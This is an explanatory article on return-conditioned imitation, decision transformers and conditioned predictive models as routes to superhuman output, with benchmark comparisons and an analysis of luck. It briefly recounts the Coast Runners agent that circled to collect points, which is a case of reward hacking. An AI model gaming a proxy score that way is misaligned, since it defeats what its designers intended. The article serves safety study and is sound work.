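# Return-conditioned imitation and conditioned predictive models as routes to superhuman output

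## Imitation, reinforcement learning, and the idea of asking an imitator for a good result

Return-conditioned imitation is a way to get better-than-typical behaviour from a model trained only to imitate. A neural network trains on records of past behaviour, each labelled with how well it turned out, and learns to predict each action from the situation and the result that followed. An operator then gives the network the current situation and a very good result, and carries out the actions it predicts. A looser version works with language models, which learn from human writing to predict how a text continues. A user who wants an excellent proof can begin the text as if an excellent mathematician were writing it.

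Researchers in AI safety care about both versions because they sit between two older approaches. Plain imitation stays close to what people already do, which is reassuring but also seems to keep it from doing much better than people. Reinforcement learning trains on results and can go much further, but it strengthens any behavior that scores well, including behavior nobody wanted. Asking an imitator for success might achieve some of the gains of reinforcement learning while staying close to what people do. But it might also bring back the pressure toward high scores that led people to prefer imitation.

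### Learning from recorded play

Suppose the maker of a boat-racing video game has kept recordings of ten thousand races by human players. At each step a player faces a situation (the boat's position, the rivals, the water ahead), which technical papers call the state, and takes an action, such as steering left. The points the game pays at that step are the reward. One complete recording, with its situations, actions and rewards in order, is a *trajectory*. The sum of its rewards is the *return*, in this case the final score. Partway through a race, the points still to come are the *return-to-go*, which for a race ending at step $T$ is

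$$\hat{R}_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T.$$

A four-step race with rewards of 0, 20, 0 and 50 points has a return of 70, and its return-to-go at the third step is 50.

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability for each action in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Whatever produced the recordings is also a policy. Its standard name is the *behaviour policy*, as in Jaeger and Geiger's tutorial *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In the boat game, the behaviour policy is a crowd of players whose skill varies widely.

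The simplest way to use the archive is to copy the play in it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, and treats *behavioural cloning* as the field's foundational method. For each step of every race, the procedure gives the network the recorded situation, compares its output with the player's action, and adjusts the weights to make that action more probable. Training does not use the final scores. If 700 of 1,000 recorded boats went left at a fork, a good clone goes left there about 70% of the time, whether or not left is a good choice.

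Reinforcement learning uses the scores and usually ignores what people did. It seeks a policy with the highest expected return, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$. The policy starts by playing the game more or less at random, and training makes the actions that led to high returns more probable. This requires only a measure of how well things went, not examples of the right action. Jaeger and Geiger point out that because the policy gathers its own data, it can also discover solutions that a fixed set of human examples might not contain. They credit the method with world-class play in Go and chess and with above-human results on every game in the Atari benchmark, a standard collection of old video games.

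A learner can use scores without learning by acting. *Offline* reinforcement learning does this by training only on a fixed dataset. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes this setting as harder because the learner cannot try something and see what happens. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Google DeepMind, 2023) applied the method at large scale, with a dataset taken from millions of human games of the strategy game StarCraft II. It trained both cloned and offline reinforcement learning agents on this dataset and reported a 90% win rate against an earlier cloned agent. A fixed archive of human play can therefore produce an agent much stronger than an earlier clone of such play, though this result falls far short of showing that the agent could beat the best player in the archive.

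### Why copying looks safe and looks limited

The safety case for copying is that recordings contain a lot of information that the score leaves out. Human racers mostly try to finish the course, even if the points alone would not make them, because they know what a race is for. A clone of those players picks up this habit without anyone having to write it down. It also starts out competent and doesn't need to try dangerous things to learn that they are dangerous. These are reasons to favour copying by default, but they don't guarantee that it is safe, because a clone can behave oddly in situations the recordings lack, and some of the people in any large archive behave badly.

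*Outcome optimization*, choosing or training behaviour by how highly its results score, gives up that protection. The best-known example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The intended goal was to finish the race as quickly as possible, but DeepMind (2020) recounts that the agent was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the track, so its best policy was to go in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The agent in OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) scored on average 20% higher than human players but was useless as a racer. The points were a *proxy score*, a measured quantity that stands in for what the designers want and can rise without it. OpenAI concluded more generally that designers often cannot capture exactly what they want and fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

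Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that an imitating agent is not generally designed to outperform its expert, although they list exceptions that add a mechanism for improving the policy. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) presents one such mechanism, which learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations and then trains a policy on that reward. The trained policies beat the best demonstration in 8 of 9 simulated robot and Atari tasks. But this method exceeds the demonstrations by going back to outcome optimization, with a learned reward in place of a given one.

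There is a short proof of the ceiling for a simple case. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who each give a probability $f_i(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer $y$ in situation $x$, with each training example coming from an expert picked at random. A perfect imitator reproduces the average,

$$\bar{f}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

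Expected reward is linear in these probabilities, so the imitator's expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards and cannot exceed the best expert's. The proof depends on its assumptions, especially that all the experts answer the same mix of situations equally often. If some experts appear mainly in situations they handle well, even plain imitation might beat every expert, according to the paper.

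They also found a way past the ceiling that involves no reward. *Low-temperature sampling* means taking the model's most probable answer nearly every time, where ordinary sampling would draw answers in proportion to their probability. This works like a majority vote among the experts, which cancels mistakes that only a few of them make. The team trained models to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess, keeping only players below a chosen rating. Models whose data stopped at a rating of 1000 or 1300 both played at around 1500 when sampled this way. A model whose data stopped at 1500 showed no such gain, which they connect to less diversity in its data. Even the models that improved were slightly below the 1552 rating the team measured for the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish that they used as an opponent, and cancelling errors can only bring out moves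 that were already common among the players.

### Asking for the part that went well

Conditioning is a different way to try to get past the ceiling. It relies on the boat archive containing good races as well as typical ones, which behavioural cloning blends together. Return-conditioned imitation separates them by adding the return to the input, so the network learns $\pi(a \mid s, R)$, the probability of each action given the situation and the score that followed.

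At the fork described earlier, 700 boats went left and 300 went right. If 50 of the left-hand boats and 150 of the right-hand boats finished with more than 900 points, then 75% of the 200 high-scoring boats went right. A network that has learned the whole archive, including the scores, will therefore go right about 75% of the time when the operator asks for more than 900 points. When asked for 900 or less, it will go left about 81% of the time, because 650 of the other 800 boats did. The weak races can stay in the training data, and the network learns from them how the boat handles and what a weak race looks like.

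Between the two requests nothing in the network changed. Training alters the weights; conditioning only chooses an input. Much of the hope for the method comes from this difference. A reinforcement learner pushes its weights toward higher scores through a long series of trials, and each trial is another chance to stumble on something like the circling boat. A conditioned imitator that trains once on human races has had no such trials. If no human player circled for points, circling should remain improbable under any score that human players really reached. (If a few did, and scored well by it, a request for a high score will favour them, and the protection weakens.)

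The idea carries over to language models, though the text they learn from can label a bad result as good. A language model is the main example of a *predictive model*, one that outputs what it expects to observe next given what it has been shown. When it has been trained on text but not yet trained further, it is called a *base model*. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describe a prompt as a way of telling such a model that some text exists in the world. The model infers what sort of source would have produced that text and continues accordingly. They call this an *observation conditional*, and stress that it can only concern what the model could observe, not the facts behind it. The score in the boat archive is a true record of the points, whereas a statement in a prompt that a proof is correct is just more text, and plenty of text on the internet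 makes that statement wrongly.

In the narrow sense, conditioning a model means only choosing its input. Hubinger and colleagues also use the word for fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, when its effect is to pick out part of what the model already predicted. The broader usage is reasonable because choosing an input and fine-tuning can sometimes lead to the same behaviour. The narrow usage makes it easier to keep track of whether anyone has trained the weights to increase a score.

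### Where the idea came from

Return-conditioned imitation was first developed for reasons other than safety. In December 2019, Schmidhuber's *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* proposed giving a learner rewards as commands, such as to get a lot of reward within a certain time, instead of having it predict them. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues built the first practical version in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019), attracted by the simplicity and stability of ordinary supervised learning. In the same month, Kumar, Peng and Levine published a closely related method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), based on the principle that a mediocre attempt is a perfect example of how to get a mediocre result. They acknowledged that it still performed significantly worse than the best reinforcement learning algorithms. In both methods, the agent learned from experience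 it collected itself rather than by imitating people. In 2021, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to fixed datasets with the decision transformer, which uses the same kind of network as language models. The safety argument followed in 2022, when writers on AI alignment forums proposed that models of human behaviour, asked for good outcomes, might be less prone to strange strategies than reinforcement learners. In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues examined in detail what it would take to get useful research from a language model by prompting it to predict capable humans.

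### Three meanings of "superhuman"

"Superhuman" output can mean output better than the average demonstrator's, better than the best demonstrator's, or better than any person or group could produce. Whether these methods can achieve it depends on which of these is meant, and people often mistake claims about one for claims about another.

On the Atari game Breakout, the conditioned model of Chen and colleagues averaged 267.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. Its training data came from a program learning to play, not from human demonstrators. A model that imitated the same data without conditioning averaged 138.9, so copying alone was enough to beat the professional's score. The effect of conditioning is therefore about 129 points, but this estimate is uncertain because each model had only three runs and the scores varied widely between them.

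Beating the average demonstrator is the least demanding goal for the method. The archive must contain good races, and those races must have scored well for reasons that will also apply to future races. The main worry is luck, since some high scores come from bad decisions that happened to turn out well.

Beating the best demonstrator requires a result that no single recording contains. How impressive that is depends on who is in the archive. The chess models above beat their best demonstrator but were still much weaker than a strong amateur, whereas beating a world champion in the data would mean beating everyone. Such a result could come from recombination, where the model joins a good opening from one race to a good finish from another. In a small example from Chen and colleagues, a model trained only on random walks through a network of points produced shortest paths to a goal. Another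 possibility is to request a score higher than any on record and hope the pattern continues. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classes a request far above the recorded range as extrapolation, about which the training objective guarantees nothing.

Human records contain no examples of output better than any person or group could produce. Hubinger and colleagues place the boundary at what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They hope that careful conditioning can safely reach most of what falls below this boundary, which would already be far more than any one author in the training data could do. They expect the approach to fail above it, because the most likely source of work that no humans could have produced is an AI, so the model will predict what an AI would write.

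## How a policy is trained on returns and then asked for a high one

A return-conditioned imitator trains once on the whole archive. At run time, an operator chooses a target return, and a simple loop lowers that target as the policy earns points.

### From a recording to a request

The four-step boat race from the previous section had rewards of 0, 20, 0 and 50. Before training, a program labels each step of the recording with its return-to-go, which gives 70, 70, 50 and 50. Each labeled step is a training example, so the race supplies four. In the first, the network's input is the starting situation and the number 70, and the correct output is the action the player took there. In the last, the input is the fourth situation and the number 50.

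For each example the network outputs a probability for every action. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible across all the trajectories $\tau$ in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, which means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, \hat{R}_t).$$

If the network gives the player's left turn a probability of 0.25, that step adds 1.39 to the loss. At a probability of 0.8, it adds only 0.22. (For continuous actions, such as the angle of a rudder, Chen and colleagues instead use the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions.) The return is only an input. It doesn't weight the examples, so the loss counts a terrible race as much as a brilliant one and doesn't favour high scores.

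At run time the return hasn't happened yet, so the operator supplies a number. Suppose the operator asks for 90 points in a new four-step race:

| Step | Steps left | Target fed in | Reward received | Target afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 3 | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 1 | 60 | 50 | 10 |

At each step the network receives the current situation and target and predicts an action. The boat carries out the action, and the program subtracts the reward from the target. This keeps the target's meaning the same as in training, where a target of 60 appeared only on steps with 60 points still to come. So once the boat has collected 30 of its 90 points, the target should be 60.

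This race ends on 80 points, ten short of the request, and nothing in the loop corrects the shortfall. The network doesn't estimate how many points each action would bring or compare actions by their results. A penalty raises the target, which can make it unreachable from any state. Srivastava and colleagues found this problem in the game LunarLander and capped the target at an estimate of the best achievable return.

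### What each version feeds in

In upside-down reinforcement learning, each command specifies a return and the number of steps in which to earn it, called the horizon. Both numbers count down during the run. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with four states. From the starting state, one action earns 1 point and ends the episode. Another earns 2 points but leads to a step that loses 1 point. An agent commanded to earn exactly 1 point should therefore take the first action if the horizon is one step and the second if it is two.

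A deadline also yields a lot of training data. In Schmidhuber's original proposal, any stretch of a recorded run can be a training example, labelled with the return it earned and the time it took, so a single run of 1,000 steps provides roughly half a million examples. He also suggests an extra input that changes the request from "this much" to "more than this much". The network can learn to use it from stretches labelled with half or three-quarters of the return they earned. The practical version built by Srivastava and colleagues trains only on stretches that run to the end of an episode.

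They had trouble getting ordinary networks to use the command. Appending it to the description of the situation gave very inconsistent results, so they switched to designs in which the command multiplies signals inside the network, which makes it hard to ignore. With this change, the average scores of one LunarLander agent closely tracked the scores requested (a correlation of about 0.98). The agent could still produce low scores on request, even though the later stages of its training used mostly high-scoring episodes. Kumar and colleagues settled on a similar design for their reward-conditioned policies.

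Reward-conditioned policies take as input either the return-to-go or the *advantage*, which is the return-to-go minus the return that a separately trained network predicted from that situation. A boat that is already in the lead will probably score well even after a poor decision, so that decision gets a high return-to-go. The advantage corrects for this by subtracting the return expected from the boat's position. Kumar and colleagues tested both forms on fixed datasets of a million steps from a partly trained policy. The return version did about as well as plain cloning, and the advantage version did better than the average of its data. But computing an advantage requires a learned estimate of future return, which is one of the things that conditioning on returns was meant to avoid.

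The decision transformer drops the explicit deadline and adds memory. It reads a trajectory as one sequence that lists the return-to-go, the situation and the action for each step, in that order, and it predicts each action from the items before it. It sees only the last $K$ steps, which is 30 for most of the Atari games and 20 for most of the simulated robots. Memory mattered a great deal on Atari. When Chen and colleagues cut $K$ to 1, the score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout and from 106.1 to 2.5 on Pong. They suggest that the data mixes many policies of different quality, and that seeing earlier steps helps the network identify which policy produced the actions.

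| Version | Input besides the current situation | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Upside-down reinforcement learning | Desired return and steps left | The agent's own attempts |
| Reward-conditioned policies | Return-to-go or advantage | The agent's own attempts, or a fixed dataset |
| Decision transformer | Return-to-go, plus the returns-to-go, situations and actions of recent steps | A fixed dataset |

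### The 2021 results

The main alternatives to return conditioning on fixed data are *value-based* methods, which learn a function $Q(s, a)$, an estimate of the return that will follow action $a$ in situation $s$, and then favour actions with high estimates. They can overrate an action that nobody in the data tried, because no new experience corrects the mistake. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Chen and colleagues took as the state of the art, therefore lowers the estimates for actions outside the dataset. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the decision transformer needs no such safeguard because it doesn't optimize against a learned estimate, and so doesn't exploit the estimate's errors.

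The Atari experiment used 500,000 of the 50 million recorded steps that a DQN agent, a reinforcement learning program, took while learning to play. The scores use the same scale as before, with the professional gamer at 100 and random play at 0.

| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Cloning all data | Cloning the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
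| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Conditioning helped a lot on Breakout and somewhat on Pong. On Qbert it did not improve on cloning, and CQL scored almost seven times as high. On Seaquest no method came close to the gamer's score.

In Breakout, the decision transformer averaged 76.9 raw points, far above the gamer's 30 but below the best games in its training data. Those games, recorded from a DQN agent, were worth about 90 points, which the team used as the target. The agent had already learned to play that well by trial and error, a head start that an archive of human games wouldn't offer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that human data is enough to pass the best human.

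The team's other main test used D4RL, a public collection of fixed datasets. Its locomotion tasks involve three simulated robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Each robot has a "medium" dataset from a policy that scores about a third as well as an expert, a "medium-replay" dataset from the practice that led up to a medium policy, and a "medium-expert" dataset that combines medium and expert behaviour in equal parts. On a scale where an expert policy scores 100, the decision transformer averaged 74.7 over these nine datasets, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for cloning. (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* sets the 74.7 beside 54.2 for CQL and 47.7 for cloning, but those two averages include a fourth task, Reacher. With Reacher included, the decision transformer's average is 69.2.)

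The decision transformer's lead over CQL didn't last. Chen and colleagues had copied CQL's scores from its original paper. Later that year, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, ran CQL on a corrected release of the datasets, and its score rose from 48.6 to 97.8 on Hopper's medium-replay data and from 26.7 to 86.1 on Walker's. In the new run, CQL averaged 80.6 over the same nine datasets, ahead of the decision transformer's 74.7.

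The decision transformer has a more durable advantage when rewards arrive late. When Chen and colleagues withheld all of Hopper's rewards until the final step, CQL's score on the medium-expert data fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3. A value-based method has to pass information about a reward backwards, from each step's estimate to the one before it, and over a long episode that information can get lost. Return-to-go labels attach the eventual result to every step at once. Srivastava and colleagues saw a similar pattern in agents that gathered their own data.

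### Cloning only the best recordings

A cruder way to use the returns is to throw away the weak recordings and clone the rest. Chen and colleagues tried this too, keeping the best 10%, 25% or 40% of the data. If it works as well as conditioning, the conditioned network may be doing little more than picking out its best demonstrations.

On the robot tasks, cloning the best 10% worked about as well as the decision transformer. It averaged 56.7 over eight medium and medium-replay datasets, including Reacher. The paper gives 56.1 for the decision transformer, though the eight scores it lists average 54.9. Both methods did much better than cloning everything, which scored 39.5.

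Another test, called Key-to-Door, shows that both methods can perform well after training on poor data. The agent has to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. The training data came from random behaviour, which succeeds 3.1% of the time. With 10,000 such recordings, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, cloning only the successful recordings 95.1%, and CQL 13.3%. The first two methods far outperformed the average demonstrator without any trial and error during training, but the transformer did no better than cloning with a one-line filter.

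The Atari results were the opposite. There were only 500,000 steps of data, so keeping the best 10% left 50,000, and the Breakout score dropped to 28.5. Cloning more of the data did better, and conditioning on all of it did better still. This suggests that conditioning is most useful when recordings are scarce, because weak games still contain information about how the game works. Another practical drawback of filtering is that finding the right cut-off takes test runs in the real environment.

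### A smaller network and the choice of target

Emmons and colleagues asked how much of the decision transformer's performance depended on the transformer. They named the whole family of methods RvS, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning, and used a plain network with two hidden layers and no memory. They gave the network the average return-to-go per step instead of the total.

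On twelve locomotion datasets (the earlier nine plus three of random behaviour), their network averaged 54.7, compared with 57.0 for the decision transformer, 56.2 for cloning the best 10% and 63.0 for CQL. The transformer seems to have added little on these tasks, where the current readings from the robot's body contain nearly everything the network needs. This may not hold for Atari, which they didn't test and where removing the memory lowered scores so much.

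They also tested different targets on Walker's medium-expert data, which contains one cluster of mediocre behaviour and one of expert behaviour. The robot scored about 70 when they asked for 100, and about 105 when they asked for 110. The network could imitate either cluster but couldn't produce anything in between, and nobody could have guessed from the data alone that 110 would work much better than 100. They tuned the target for every task, using values from 40 to 110. So conditioning has its own version of the cut-off problem, and choosing the target brings back some trial and error.

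The most worrying result for applying the method to human data comes from Franka Kitchen, a set of tasks in which a robot arm does things like open a microwave and flip a switch. Trained on recorded human demonstrations of these tasks, plain cloning averaged 51.5 and return-conditioning averaged 1.0. When Emmons and colleagues instead conditioned the same kind of network on a goal (a state in which every subtask is complete), it averaged 54.0.

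They don't explain why the return-conditioned version failed so badly. The target may be part of the reason, since they asked for 110 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Also, in one of the three datasets every demonstrator completes every subtask, so the final scores are little help in telling who did well. The failure is a reason not to assume that good results on recordings of partly trained programs will carry over to human data, though I don't think it proves that return-conditioning fails there.

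### How the method ranks now

Newer comparisons leave the decision transformer with a narrow niche. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, returned to the late-reward setting, where it had looked strongest. They moved each trajectory's whole return to its final step in the nine D4RL datasets and compared five methods, with five runs of each:

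| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning the best 10%, small network | 78.2 |
| Decision transformer | 75.4 |
| Decision transformer trained on the best 10% | 72.9 |
| CQL | 40.8 |
| Cloning all data | 38.7 |

Filtered cloning scored higher on seven of the nine datasets, with about half as many weights and a third of the training time. The gap of about three points is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is safer to treat the two methods as tied on performance. Omori and colleagues argue that this result is expected when the only reward comes at the end, because the return-to-go then does little more than mark which recordings are good. The transformer did slightly worse when trained only on the best 10% of recordings, which suggests that it learns something from the weak ones.

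They found much the same on two robot-arm tasks with simple success-or-failure rewards, where filtered cloning succeeded 89% of the time and the decision transformer 86%. The team used recordings from partly trained programs because Bhargava and colleagues had found in 2024 that, on the same benchmark, plain cloning already did well on human demonstrations, while the decision transformer was stronger on machine-made ones. Together with the Kitchen result, this suggests that the method's best scores depend on data with a wide spread of quality and a clear score for each attempt, which human archives may not have.

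When rewards arrive at every step, value-based methods usually perform better. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Caunhye and Jeewa, 2025) compared methods on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. One was implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values only for actions that appear in the data and then clones those actions, giving more weight to those that turned out better than expected. In the "sparse" condition, the top quarter of trajectories received a reward of 1 and the rest 0. In the "dense" condition, rewards arrived throughout each trajectory.

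| Dataset | Sparse: decision transformer | Sparse: CQL | Sparse: IQL | Dense: decision transformer | Dense: CQL | Dense: IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 87.9 | 91.6 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 99.5 | 95.5 |
| Medium-replay | 66.3 | 72.0 | 42.1 | 88.1 | 93.0 | 97.5 |
| Medium-expert | 120.6 | 103.4 | 86.0 | 90.2 | 107.0 | 124.2 |
| Expert | 119.3 | 120.5 | 120.6 | 122.5 | 122.0 | 125.2 |

With dense rewards, IQL beat the decision transformer on all four datasets and CQL beat it on three. With sparse rewards, the decision transformer clearly won only on the medium-expert data. Oddly, it did much better there with a simple success label than with detailed rewards, probably because the label cleanly separates expert runs from mediocre ones and asking for a 1 leaves no target return to tune.

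Several of these scores exceed 100, which Caunhye and Jeewa attribute to the algorithms finding better ways of moving than the expert demonstrations contain. The scores alone can't establish that, because 100 is the score of a reference expert, and the best recorded run may have scored higher.

Like other textbooks and surveys from 2026, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes return-conditioned imitation as simple and stable to train, but warns that it may fall short when the data lacks high-return behaviour or when a high return requires joining fragments of different trajectories. Value-based methods are better at joining fragments, because an estimate learned from one trajectory can inform decisions in another that passes through the same situation. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that no offline method, value-based or otherwise, creates evidence about outcomes that the data lacks. Luck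 is another problem. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) points out that nobody had thoroughly evaluated earlier methods of this family in environments where chance affects the result.

Much of the work on improving return-conditioning now combines it with value estimates. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses Q-values to guide a return-conditioned policy, and Omori and colleagues cite a 2024 hybrid that consistently beat both the plain decision transformer and older value-based methods on D4RL. These hybrids perform better because they estimate which actions lead to high returns and push the policy toward them. This reintroduces outcome optimization, so the best-scoring variants of the decision transformer lose part of what made conditioning attractive for safety.

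## What conditioning on a high return selects, and the problem of luck

Value estimates help because they measure an action's average return. Plain return-conditioning doesn't compute that average. It favours actions that appear often in high-scoring runs, and where chance affects the score, some of those runs scored well despite the player's actions. More data doesn't solve this, because the problem is what the network learns to predict.

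### The reweighting formula

Write $\beta$ for the behaviour policy, and suppose the network has learned the archive perfectly. There are two ways to work out the probability that a player in situation $s$ takes action $a$ and goes on to earn return $R$. One starts from the action and the other from the return:

$$\beta(a \mid s)\,P(R \mid s, a) = P(R \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid s, R).$$

Dividing both sides by $P(R \mid s)$ gives the conditioned policy:

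$$\pi(a \mid s, R) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(R \mid s, a)}{P(R \mid s)}.$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) used this formula in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* to analyse the whole family of methods. The conditioned policy takes the probability that players chose each action and multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the requested return followed that action more often than usual, and below 1 if it followed less often.

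In the boat race, 30% of boats turned right at the fork. Half of those boats scored more than 900 points, compared with 20% of all boats. Conditioning on a score above 900 therefore gives the right turn a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 0.75, which matches the earlier count.

The formula limits how far conditioning can move the policy. An action that no player ever took has a probability of zero, and it stays at zero under any request. For other actions, the factor can't exceed $1/P(R \mid s)$, because $P(R \mid s, a)$ is at most 1. If one run in a hundred reaches the target, conditioning can make an action at most a hundred times as probable. (A real network learns the archive imperfectly, so it can stray outside these limits.)

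The average return doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. A value-based method ranks actions by

$$Q(s, a) = \sum_R R \cdot P(R \mid s, a),$$

which counts every result the action might have. Conditioning uses only the probability of the requested result. If an action produces that result half the time, it makes no difference whether the other half are near misses or disasters.

Conditioning on a high return finds actions that tend to occur in runs that went well, which may not be the actions that make runs go well. Boats that went right may have done better because the right-hand channel is faster. But the data would look the same if both channels were equally fast and skilled players happened to prefer the right.

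### Two small games

Brandfonbrener and colleagues built two one-step games in which the difference is large. They express the amount of chance as a variable, $\epsilon$, which is set to 0.1 here.

In the first game, a player chooses between a sure 0.9 points and a gamble that gives 1 point 10% of the time and otherwise nothing. The recorded players chose each option half the time. Out of 1,000 recordings, 500 show the safe choice and a score of 0.9, 50 show a winning gamble, and 450 show a losing one. Every recording with a score of 1 is a gamble, so a network conditioned on a score of 1 always gambles. It scores 0.1 points on average, compared with 0.9 for the safe choice. Plain cloning, which ignores the scores, would average 0.5, so conditioning on success does much worse here.

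Changing the requested score solves the problem. If asked for 0.9, the network always takes the safe option. If asked for *at least* 0.9, it takes the safe option 91% of the time, because 500 of the 550 recordings that qualify are safe ones. But the operator must know to set the target slightly below the best score in the data. The worst request in this game is the top recorded score, yet asking for roughly that score is common, and Chen and colleagues did so on Breakout.

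The second game has only two possible scores, 0 and 1. The good action pays 1 point 90% of the time and the bad action 10% of the time, but only one player in ten chose the good action:

| Action | Recordings out of 1,000 | Recordings that scored 1 | Recordings that scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Bad | 900 | 90 | 810 |

A network asked for 1 point imitates the 180 winners, half of whom chose badly and got lucky. It therefore picks the good action half the time and earns 0.5 points on average, against a possible 0.9. That is much better than cloning, which would earn 0.18, but no other target does better. A request for 0 points produces the good action about 1% of the time, and the recordings contain no other scores. Training only on the best recordings doesn't help either, since those are the same 180.

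The good action succeeds nine times as often as the bad one, but nine times as many players chose the bad one, so the two actions appear equally often among the successes. Human records might have the same problem in any field where chance matters greatly and most people follow a mediocre strategy. The few people with a good strategy would be hard to find among the many who got lucky with a poor one.

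Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained real networks on this second game, using 10,000 recorded plays at each of several settings of the odds. The decision transformer, plain cloning and filtered cloning all learned poor policies, as the formula predicts.

### When conditioning does work

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also proved that return-conditioning works well under certain conditions. Their Theorem 1 assumes unlimited data and a network that learns it perfectly. A task lasts $H$ steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, $f(s)$ is the target that the network receives in situation $s$, and $J(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$. The theorem has three conditions:

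1. *The data cover the target.* From every starting situation $s_1$, at least a fraction $\alpha_f$ of the recorded runs earned exactly the requested return.
2. *The environment is nearly deterministic.* For each situation and action there is one normal result, and the chance of any other reward or next situation is at most $\epsilon$.
3. *The target is consistent.* It falls by the reward received at each step, so $f(s) = f(s') + r$. The run-time loop described earlier already does this.

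The conditioned policy's average return then falls short of the request by at most

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_f} + 2\right)H^2.$$

For a suitable target, the gap to the best possible policy is almost as small, with a 3 in place of the 2. If nothing after the start is random, and the operator asks for the best achievable return from each starting situation, the conditioned policy is optimal.

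The guarantee weakens quickly as outcomes become more random. Suppose a task has ten steps and a highest possible return of 10, and one run in ten reached the target. If chance alters the outcome of one step in a thousand, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points. At one step in a hundred, the bound is 12 points, which is more than the whole range of possible returns, so it guarantees nothing.

The ratio $\epsilon/\alpha_f$ in the bound shows why ambitious requests are the most exposed to luck. If accidents happen in one run in a hundred and half of all runs reach the target, accidents can explain only a small part of the successes. If only one run in a hundred reaches the target, they could explain all of them. An operator who wants to pass the typical demonstrator has to ask for something that few demonstrators achieved, and the rarer the result, the larger the share of it that luck might account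 for. The theorem gives a worst case, and rare results often do come from rare skill. But the score alone can't tell the operator which it was. (Long tasks make the coverage condition hard to meet even without chance, a problem that belongs with asking for more than the best recorded result.)

The benchmarks in the previous section hardly test the problem of luck. The simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or close to it, and *You Can't Count on Luck* points out that in such settings an agent can succeed by replaying a sequence of actions that worked once. Its examples of real tasks with uncertain results include driving a car and having a conversation. The decision transformer's good scores are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on most of the work people do.

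Wang and colleagues argue that even in a deterministic environment, errors and randomness in the policy itself can have an effect similar to luck. Suppose a few expert pilots got the best scores in the archive by taking a shortcut between rocks. A network conditioned on such a score will also take the shortcut, but if it steers slightly less precisely than the experts, it may do worse than it would have in open water.

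### Labelling runs with an average

*You Can't Count on Luck* notes that in the runs selected for ending well, every gamble succeeded. A network trained on those runs is in effect copying players in a world where gambling is safe. No policy could produce that set of runs in the real environment.

The paper's example has three actions, which the recorded players chose equally often. The first always scores 1 point. The second scores 1 point half the time but averages −2.5 overall, and the third also loses points on average. Of the recordings that scored 1, two-thirds show the first action and one-third show the second. A network conditioned on a score of 1 chooses actions in those proportions, so it averages 1 × 2/3 − 2.5 × 1/3, or about −0.17. In the experiment, return-conditioning averaged −0.02 even with the best choice of target.

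The paper then proves which targets a conditioned policy can hit reliably, again with unlimited data. Let $z$ be the requested outcome, such as a return or a final position. The policy achieves $z$ consistently if and only if

$$P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}) = P(s_t \mid s_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, z).$$

Once the starting situation and the actions are known, learning that the run achieved $z$ must reveal nothing more about how the environment responded. "Chose the safe action" passes this test, but "scored 1 point" fails it, because anyone who knows that a gambler scored 1 also knows that the gamble paid off.

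The remedy is to keep the method but label each run with the average score of all runs that show the same behaviour, instead of the score it happened to get. In the second small game, the 100 recordings of the good action would all be labelled 0.9, including the ten that scored nothing, and the 900 recordings of the bad action would be labelled 0.1. A network asked for 0.9 would then choose the good action every time.

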